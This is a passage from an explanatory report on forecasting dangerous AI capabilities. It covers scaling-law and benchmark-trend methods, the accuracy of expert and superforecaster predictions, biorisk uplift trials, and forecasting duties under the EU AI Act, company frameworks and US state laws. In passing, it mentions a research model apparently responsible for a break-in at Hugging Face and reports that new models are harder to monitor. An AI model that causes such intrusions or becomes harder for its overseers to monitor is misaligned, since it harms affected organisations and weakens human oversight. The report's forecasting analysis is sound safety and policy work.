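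The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source. This may hold fairly well for ordinary users if the developer tests with queries from a trial release, but it won't hold for attackers, who change their requests when they see what works. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a few hundred thousand queries, while popular models receive billions. They suggest continuing to measure the highest probabilities after release, so the developer can update the forecast as people find new ways to use the model.

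## Public trends and expert judgement, and how well they have done

Regulators, independent researchers and rival companies can't use most of the methods described so far, because they don't have the developer's small training runs, data or checkpoints. They can instead extrapolate from models' release dates and public test scores, or ask experts what to expect. Forecasts of both kinds are usually public, so anyone can check them later.

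### Scaling laws from other people's models

An ordinary scaling law requires a series of models trained with the same recipe. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 pretrained models from 21 families that others had already released. They collected the models' scores on eight common benchmarks and looked for underlying ability factors using principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping scores with a few combined ones. The first factor, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, explained almost 80 percent of the variation between models. Adding a second factor for reasoning and a third for programming brought this to about 97 percent.

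Within each family, the first factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families gained more from the same compute than others. The method therefore uses two formulas:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β·S + α)))

S is a model's factor score (or several of them) and C is its training compute. θ and ν differ between families. β and α depend on the task but are the same for every family, so models from all families can help fit the second curve. Closed models can help too, because fitting it requires only their benchmark scores.

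Suppose models with a factor score of 1 complete 12 percent of a set of hacking exercises, and models with a score of 2 complete 27 percent. On a logistic curve through these two points, a model with a score of 3 should complete 50 percent. If the score in the planned model's family rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in compute, raising it from 2 to 3 will take 100 times as much compute.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. The predictions were good on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and much better than predictions from compute alone. The team also predicted GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, using only models that scored at least 10 points lower. The best evidence comes from a check in September 2024, when they compared the curves they had published that May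 with the scores of 20 newer models. The curves for the emergent tasks held up, even for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

Curves fitted to a dozen well-chosen models were nearly the same as those fitted to the full set of 47. Zhang and colleagues recovered most of their boundary with about a fifth of the testing. Such savings are valuable if each attempt at a dangerous task costs thousands of dollars.

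Before training, though, the planned model has no benchmark scores, so its factors can't be calculated directly. A forecaster can estimate them from compute, but this leaves out improvements in methods since the family's earlier models. General benchmarks could also miss a specialised skill such as virology.

### Six ways to forecast the best models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, looked for a method that outsiders could use before a model exists. The study, from Apollo Research and the research training programme MATS, compared six methods, three starting from training compute and three from release date. For each starting point, one method fits an S-curve directly to benchmark scores. The other two first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve.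 One uses Ruan and colleagues' first factor as that measure, and the other uses a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 existing models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

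| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First ability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably did better with an intermediate measure because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecasts because both are public for almost every leading model. Those forecasts looked almost a year ahead, but some of the test periods were only two months long, so the 9.5-point error is a somewhat optimistic guide to their accuracy.

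They made two forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, because a model's score depends heavily on the set-up around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with their plain set-up, which gave it a command line, Python and a file editor. The best public set-up with the same model solved 62.2 percent. They also made two forecasts for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts score 1, they had data only from plain set-ups.

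Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores reached by the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey by the website AI Digest. The survey had 421 respondents. It closed on 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), about a month before the Apollo study came out.

| Test | Trend forecast, plain set-up | Trend forecast, strong set-up | Survey median | Best score by end of 2025 |
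|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54–55% | 85–87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best scores should be compared with the trend method's forecasts for strong set-ups, which were 4 to 6 points too high on software and 16 points too low on hacking. The forecast for RE-Bench was far too low, though the actual score covers only five of the seven tasks. The method's best guess was that models would match the human experts around December 2026. They did so about a year earlier, which was still within the 95 percent interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

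Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models from before the move to longer reasoning. They also noted that strong set-ups added only 11 points to the Cybench forecast, against about 30 for SWE-Bench Verified, probably because few people had tried hard to raise Cybench scores. If past scores on a test come from weak elicitation, the trend will underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the next model.

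The survey respondents did well on RE-Bench and were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, where they predicted 40 percent and the best score was 40.7 percent. Their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI concluded from their written explanations that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, while many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. A forecast of the best published score is partly a forecast of what companies will disclose, so a safety team should ask forecasters about the ability itself.

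### Scoring a probability

A forecast like "66 percent on Cybench" can be scored by how far off it was. For a forecast that something has a certain chance of happening, the usual measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 10 percent to an event that happens scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.01. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

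Forecasters get the best average score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they actually believe. If events like this happen 10 percent of the time, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.09 on average, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of zero and 0.13 for a forecast of 30 percent.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework during 2025. OpenAI raised them in all three areas where the question could be settled.

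| Rating that OpenAI might raise | Median probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the biological one shows how a forecast can go wrong. OpenAI would raise that rating if a model helped experts develop a new kind of threat, or gave someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models wouldn't invent new threats, but they underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

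The Brier score is not ideal for rare disasters because it barely distinguishes between low probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.98 and one who gave it 10 percent gets 0.81, although the first thought it ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, −ln(p), separates them more clearly, with penalties of 4.6 and 2.3. A language model's loss on a single token is calculated the same way.

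### Experts and superforecasters

Researchers who collect expert forecasts usually ask each person separately for a probability or a range, with reasons, and take the median. In some studies, participants also see one another's answers and can revise their own. Many panels include superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

One of the largest such forecasting exercises, held in 2022, involved 169 experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, which earned them Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters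 gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

The participants overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. Across all the settled questions, typical individuals did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the extrapolation either. An expert panel should therefore have to show why its forecast differs from a simple extrapolation.

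In a later study, most forecasters were wrong about a capability much closer to a real danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test.

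The survey had also asked how much such a result would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them, so the experts' estimates implied that the risk was now about five times their baseline. But when the institute asked a different panel a similar question later in 2025, the median was still 0.3 percent. People may give more weight to an imagined test result than to a real one, though this is weak evidence because the panels and definitions differed.

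Experts in the same survey also estimated how much precautions would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert estimated a yearly risk of 1.25 percent. With better protection against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median estimate fell to 0.4 percent. Such estimates can help a developer choose between precautions, even if the experts are wrong about when the ability will arrive.

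In the spring of 2026, forecasters again underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel on METR's 80 percent time horizon, which is the time a person would need for software tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the year-end forecast.

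Forecasts of AI's mathematical research were even further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

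### When better scores don't mean more harm

Experts have also made the opposite mistake. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

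| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages are five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial couldn't have detected a small benefit from AI. It is still strong evidence against the 27 percent forecast, because with four successes among 77 people, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13 percent.

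A model that can answer experts' questions about virology may do little for a beginner who has to keep cells alive. This gap between test scores and practical help is smaller for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could match or beat experts on computer-based biology tasks when they used AI models. Hacking is also done on a computer, so test scores should be a better guide to harm from hacking than to harm from laboratory biology.

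Measuring uplift on a harmful task takes months, because it requires trials with human participants, and by then there is often a newer model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting it from public benchmarks instead. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and suggest fitting a regression to past trials:

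U ~ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on a benchmark, and each β is how much uplift changes when that score rises by one unit. For hacking, the benchmarks might be a general programming test and a test of writing exploits. A developer who knows the β values could estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run human trials only for spot checks and worrying cases.

To fit the formula, researchers need trials of the same harmful task with many models, and each trial needs a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations, spread across several tasks. Four didn't state their sample size, four gave no figures for uplift, and only one released its data. The reported ratios are also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.5 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons and 1.82 for a task about reconstructing a virus.

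Larger trials would help, but they are expensive. If 5 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 80 people per group to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, and about 720 to have the same chance of detecting a twofold one. None of the published evaluations that compared separate groups and reported the size of those groups had more than 25 people in each.

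The formula also has two mathematical problems. First, U is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but a regression can't use an infinite value. Predicting the success rates with and without AI separately would avoid this. Second, benchmark scores tend to rise together, as Ruan and colleagues' first factor shows, so a handful of trials isn't enough to tell which benchmark matters. Replacing the many benchmarks with one or two ability factors would make the formula easier to fit, but could miss specialised skills.

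For now, the proposal is mainly a reason to collect better data. The Active Site trial found an uplift of 0.79 with models of roughly the same generation as the one that beat the virologists on their test. A regression fitted only to written tests would probably have predicted a much larger uplift.

### Which mistakes recur

When forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong, progress was usually faster than predicted. Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own early forecasts were too slow, partly because they assumed a pace between an older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Todd also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as trivial, though it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

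Forecasts that assume very rapid progress have sometimes been too fast. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Todd later put it at 70 to 90 percent. Many survey respondents also expected SWE-Bench Verified scores to keep climbing quickly, but scores are harder to predict near the top of a test, where some of the remaining questions may be faulty.

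Overconfidence was a bigger problem in these examples than a slightly wrong central estimate. Pimpale and colleagues were a year off on RE-Bench, but their interval was wide enough to include the result. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3 percent chance, so a regulator who relied on that figure would have had little reason to prepare.

These errors are hard to avoid by choosing better forecasters. Virologists made worse predictions than superforecasters about the Active Site trial, despite knowing far more about laboratory work, but superforecasters did worse than experts on AI benchmarks. One explanation for both results is that superforecasters tend to expect small changes, which makes them more accurate when a new tool makes little difference and less accurate when a technology is improving quickly. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were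 about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accuracy on the 2022 questions was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record is little reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

A developer can still use the size of past errors to set a safety margin. On the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey that used percentages, the median forecast ranged from 7 points too high to 20 points too low, averaging 6 or 7 points too low. A margin equal to that average would have been too small for Cybench, the test closest to a capability of concern. A forecaster who expects a score of 50 on a similar hacking test should therefore allow for the largest underestimate, 20 points, and prepare for 70.

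## What developers, deployers and regulators must each forecast

Current laws do not appear to require developers to predict a model's score on a hacking test, for example, and prepare for a higher one. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers to predict whether a planned model's training compute will pass a fixed threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies have signed a voluntary code under which they estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, but a developer can apparently comply with them without predicting what its next model will be able to do.

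### Reporting a model's compute before training

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A model counts as one of these if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that the model will pass it.

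Developers have to plan and set aside computing power long before they use it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore advises them to estimate a model's total compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer keeps comparing actual and expected compute with the threshold for as long as it works on the model. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it.

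A common approximation for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. If reinforcement learning then adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds it. A developer that plans this much reinforcement learning from the start should notify the Commission before pretraining begins.

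Forecasting compute is far easier than making the other forecasts because the developer decides how much to use. But a compute estimate is of very little use for predicting specific capabilities, such as whether the model will be better at virology or at hacking.

The Commission asks for more when a developer claims that its model won't match the most advanced ones despite its training compute. The developer should then supply what it knows about the model's abilities, including benchmark scores forecast from scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's design, data, training methods and expected tools. Developers seeking an exemption therefore have the clearest duty to forecast a particular model's scores, but they also have an obvious reason to forecast low.

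The Commission puts the burden of proof on developers that seek an exemption. Suppose the best existing model scores 70 on a relevant benchmark, and a developer predicts that its new model will score 65, with a typical error of 10 points. The new model still has a 31 percent chance of matching or beating the existing one, so the forecast is weak grounds for an exemption. Planned safeguards don't count as grounds. A developer that receives an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially.

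These duties are in force. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but postponed deadlines only for high-risk AI systems, a separate category. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers have until August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market before August 2025 comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

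*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that a developer can't escape the Act just by keeping a model to itself. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the developer uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. This might cover a model that writes the code for a company's main product, but it less clearly covers a research model used only in tests, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

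### Dates, margins and outlooks in the European code

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The code contains the "similarly safe or safer" test. A developer that doesn't sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, has to convince the Commission in some other way that it complies.

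Signatories divide each main risk into tiers, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

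A useful estimate might be a 10 percent chance of reaching the next cyber tier by March, 50 percent by September and 90 percent by the following June. An estimate of "between 2027 and 2030" also seems to fit the wording, but it would give a security team little to plan with. The developer also doesn't have to say which planned model will reach the tier.

A developer's models can also reach the highest tier it has defined. In September 2026, Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's own framework. If OpenAI uses the same levels for the code, it needs to define a higher one before it can estimate when its models will reach it.

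Measure 4.1 requires the developer to set a safety margin that takes into account weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The measure doesn't mention keeping a record of what the developer predicted for earlier models and what they turned out to do, but the developer can't properly consider historical accuracy without one.

Measure 4.2 comes closest to making a forecast binding. A developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If the developer can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, then before continuing it must take steps to keep them acceptable, such as adding safeguards or restricting release, and assess them again. The measure doesn't define "soon" or specify how likely the risks must be to become unacceptable, so one company might act on a 10 percent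 chance that the next month of reinforcement learning will take a model past a tier, while another might wait until the chance is above half.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the developer's predictions in stages.

| When the AI Office receives it | Document | What the developer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of the developer learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Notification | Training compute |
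| Within about five weeks of the notification | Safety framework | When its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| By release, or up to 15 business days later with the office's agreement | Report on the model | How it will develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ |
| At least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Updated report | The same, revised |

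The six-month outlook in Measure 7.3 covers the methods the developer plans to use, the likely changes in its models' abilities and tendencies, and any new safeguards. The report should also describe any foreseeable conditions in which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Measure 7.5 gives the discovery of scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models as an example of what a developer should tell the AI Office. The discovery that models could learn to reason at length would have been worth reporting because it suggested a new way to improve them.

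Under this schedule, the AI Office learns a planned model's compute early but gets its test results only around release. Until then, the office's best description of the model's abilities will probably be the outlook in the company's report on its previous model. Samwald and colleagues require only a "high-level description" in that outlook, and they accept that the company's plans may change. The office won't have this outlook for a company's first large model, because there is no previous report.

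Commitment 8 covers who in the company is responsible for managing these risks. In the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but can't also run research or products. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, advise the board on whether the process is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for dividing up these roles, which it describes as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

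None of the four roles is specifically for forecasting. The chief risk officer's staff seem the best choice to make the forecast, because a head of research who wants to start a training run has a reason to predict that it will be safe. But the small training runs and checkpoints belong to the research teams, so Measure 8.2 is important. It entitles the people responsible for risk to information and computing power as well as money and staff.

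### What the companies promise in their own frameworks

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based the decision on its rate of progress and its forecast for future models. In a document dated the previous day, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

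The two statements are compatible, because the threshold concerns the speed of a company's research, and no test of a single model can show whether it has been met. To measure a doubling, Anthropic would have to know how fast its models would have improved without AI's help. Declaring the threshold met early is the cautious choice when measurement is this difficult, though the declaration may not have been very early. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

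In early December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, as current. The policy's main promises about timing are deadlines for publishing risk reports and analyses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also lists, as a limitation of its argument about misaligned models, that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, but anyone scoring an old forecast has to use the old wording.

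In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards. Under the 2025 version, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI can have those safeguards ready in time only if it anticipates that a model will reach that level. With Astra, it had a few days of test results before it had to pause work. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has also described how its practices fit the European code.

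In 2024, Google DeepMind set a goal of having early warning before a model reaches each threshold. The company could meet that goal through testing, without stating a date or a probability. None of the promises described here commits a company to publishing a dated probability that outsiders could later score.

Some frameworks also have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer consider building more capable models if a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. To use one responsibly, a developer would have to estimate how much danger its planned model would add to the danger the competitor's model already poses, and so would need a good assessment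 of a model it didn't build.

### Deployers and companies that modify models

A deployer is a company or public body that uses a model in its work or its products. Like other outsiders, it can't use most of the developer's forecasting methods, but it knows better than the developer how it will use the model. A new hacking ability may matter little if a bank lets the model answer customers' questions, but it could be disastrous if the bank also gives the model an administrator's account on its network.

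In the EU, developers must give companies that build on their models information about the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. The European Commission's list of required information doesn't include forecasts of later versions. Under the voluntary American guideline, deployers and companies that adapt models start from whatever information the developer gives them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute directed these companies mainly to its advice on adding safeguards before deployment and watching for misuse afterwards.

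The institute also wanted cloud companies to work with developers to keep security proportionate to a model's risk of misuse. A cloud company can do this in time only if the developer shares its forecast.

Deployers need to forecast how a model's abilities will change whenever a supplier replaces it with another. A deployer can keep a fixed set of tasks from its own business, including things the model should never do, and run them on every new version. After several versions, the results will show how quickly the relevant abilities change. If a new model does something worrying, the deployer can report it through a channel the AI Office has opened for companies building on others' models, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

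Companies that train a model further may take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a sixth of the limit in this example.

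A company that exceeds the limit with such a model must notify the Commission and assess the risks as the original developer would. The company has to predict its own compute to know whether it will exceed the limit. The Commission expected few modifications to be that large when it wrote the rule in 2025.

The one-third compute limit is a poor guide to changes in dangerous abilities. Maiwald and colleagues found that a modest amount of further training restored most of what filtering had removed from protein models. Someone could undo a filter this way with far less than a third of the original compute, and so never become responsible as a developer.

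The Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. The code supports this reading by requiring signatories to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to release the model. The original developer of a model with downloadable weights should therefore include in its forecast what others could add by fine-tuning it.

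### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess whether a model has reached them. They must review those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state every three months or on another agreed schedule.

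These duties require developers to assess risk. The legal definition of catastrophic risk includes the word "foreseeable", so developers have to look ahead to some extent, but they don't have to give a date or a probability. The clearest forecast in the law is about compute. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it has used only a fraction of them so far.

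New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits from 2028. Like California's law, both appear to leave forecasting to the developer's own framework.

A developer can still create a forecasting duty for itself. California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to forecast each model's capabilities before training would be legally binding. This makes such promises more valuable, but also gives companies a reason to word them vaguely or leave them out.

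### Compute thresholds as crude forecasts

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are the simplest kind of capability forecast. Lawmakers are predicting that models trained with more compute will be the ones that need attention. Compute has the advantage of being a single number that developers know before training. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

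According to Kaplan's figures from December 2026, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Californian officials looked only at compute, they would not count those models as frontier models, although Anthropic may well apply its framework to them anyway. The European threshold does better because it covers any of them that used more than 10^25 operations. But Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so some may have been below that threshold too.

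Better training methods are the main reason a fixed threshold misses capable models. The table shows how much compute a developer would have needed in December 2026 to match a model trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, at three of the rates of improvement discussed earlier.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 2.2 × 10^24 |
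| 3 times | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.5 × 10^23 |

At the fastest rate, the figure is close to 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could stay well under the threshold and still match a model that would have exceeded it in 2024. These rates are averages over benchmarks and may not hold for every ability.

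Whether to lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A dangerous level of help with biological weapons remains dangerous as methods improve, but developers can reach it with less compute, so a threshold meant to catch that ability has to fall. The AI Act, however, defines its target models as those that match or exceed the most advanced, and the Commission doesn't regard this as a fixed level. If the leading developers keep using more compute, a threshold meant to pick out only their models has to rise, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

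The Commission can change the threshold, add benchmarks as further criteria, or designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. But designation requires evidence about the model, which will usually be available only once the model exists. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

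Replacing compute with effective compute would account for better methods, but regulators and developers would then argue about how fast methods improve, and the rate they assume changes the answers in the table more than tenfold. A low compute threshold followed by a capability forecast seems more practical. Every developer above the threshold would have to submit predicted benchmark scores, which the Commission now seeks mainly from developers who want an exemption. Developers of small models would have no extra work.

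Regulators depend on developers to report their own compute honestly. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several European organisations urge the EU to develop the ability to verify these figures itself.

### What regulators receive, and the planned joint forecast

The AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. By November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are mostly about existing models and past events. The AI Office also gives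 advisers and member states periodic summaries of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

Each developer forecasts when its own models will reach a dangerous tier, but a regulator needs to forecast when any company's model will, because the public is at risk from that point. Suppose five developers each report a 20 percent chance of passing a dangerous cyber tier within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one will pass it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. If all five would pass or fall short together, for example because they depend on the same new method, it is 20 percent. The true figure is probably in between, and a regulator that averaged the five reports would get 20 percent, the lowest possible figure.

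A joint forecast could address this. Samwald and colleagues allow signatories to base their estimated dates partly on surveys and combined forecasts made with other developers, and the AI Office discussed a plan for such a forecast on 27 March 2026. There has been little public sign of progress since. CADE's summary of the signatories' meeting on 17 July doesn't mention the forecast, and the AI Office doesn't appear to have published any results. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it may have put more urgent work first.

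The idea is still a good one, because the group's median in the 2022 forecasting exercise was much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, and developers have private evidence that those forecasters lacked. Companies could send their estimates to the AI Office in confidence, and the office could publish only the combined result. Companies might still hold back their best information, since a precise date for a new ability would reveal a lot about their plans.

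The companies would also have to forecast the same thing. Each signatory defines its own tiers, so two companies' dates for the "next cyber tier" could refer to quite different abilities. Martino Lena similarly complains that the AI Office's wider work relies partly on hard-to-compare criteria that developers set for themselves. For a joint forecast, the office could choose a few common tests, such as breaking into a specified hardened network unaided, and ask every developer for the probability that one of its models will pass each one within six months and within a year.

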